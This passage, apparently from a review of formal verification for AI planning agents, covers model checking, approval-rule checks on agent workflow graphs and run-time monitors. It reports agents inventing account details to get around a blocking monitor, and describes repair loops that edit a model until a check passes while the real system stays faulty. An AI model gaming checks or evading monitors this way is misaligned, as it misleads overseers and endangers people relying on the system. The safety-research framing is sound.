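Another of the seven is PAT-Agent, which writes CSP# models. According to the review by Newcomb and Ochoa, many of its first models compile but break some requirements, and it uses the counterexamples to edit the model until the requirements hold. This is reasonable when an engineer is still designing the system and can build whatever the final model describes, but it is dangerous when the model describes a vehicle or a sea that already exists, because the counterexample may show the fault the engineer was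 looking for. For the drilling rover, a repair program could raise the starting power in the model until the check passed, while the real rover still didn't have enough power for its uplink.

The missions in this research are also short. Dantas and colleagues report that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and they found no study that used model checking on realistic software tasks, which may take hundreds of actions. They attribute the limit to state explosion. That explains the limit for checks that cover every plan, but it is less convincing for a single written plan, because a plan with 300 fixed actions has only 300 steps to follow. The harder part of checking such a plan is probably translating all 300 actions without a mistake.

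### The agent that picks the next step

Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand.

A model checker can treat a large language model as a component that might return anything, since nobody can usefully write one out as a transition system. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that take this approach. AgentVerify places the language model inside a finite-state machine and checks rules about its memory, its tools and the points that require human approval. AgentProof extracts a graph of the permitted steps from the software that runs the agent. Of 18 workflows extracted this way, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof could check graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second.

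If a safety rule passes under these conditions, it holds whatever the language model writes, as long as the software enforces the graph. The checker can prove, for example, that the agent never sends a payment without approval. It cannot prove that the agent ever reaches its goal, because a component that might return anything might return something useless every time. The method also needs a graph fixed in advance, and Dantas and colleagues say that most deployed agents generate their plans as they go.

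Language-model agents are usually checked by run-time monitoring, which tests each action before it happens, but this may not ensure that they achieve their goals. In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of two small open-weight language models, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented account details to get around it. No other group has repeated the experiment, and stronger language models might behave differently.

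A monitor could also check whether the goal would still be reachable after the proposed step. Suppose the two-site vehicle has visited A and is back at base with 1 unit of charge left. If the language model proposes going to A again, no rule about single moves forbids it. But the checker would find that the vehicle could then never visit B, and would reject the move, leaving B as the only option. Because every move uses charge, the agent also can't put off the goal forever. For a vehicle this small, the check works whatever the language model proposes, provided that the formal model has the places, routes and battery right. None of the experiments described here tested this.
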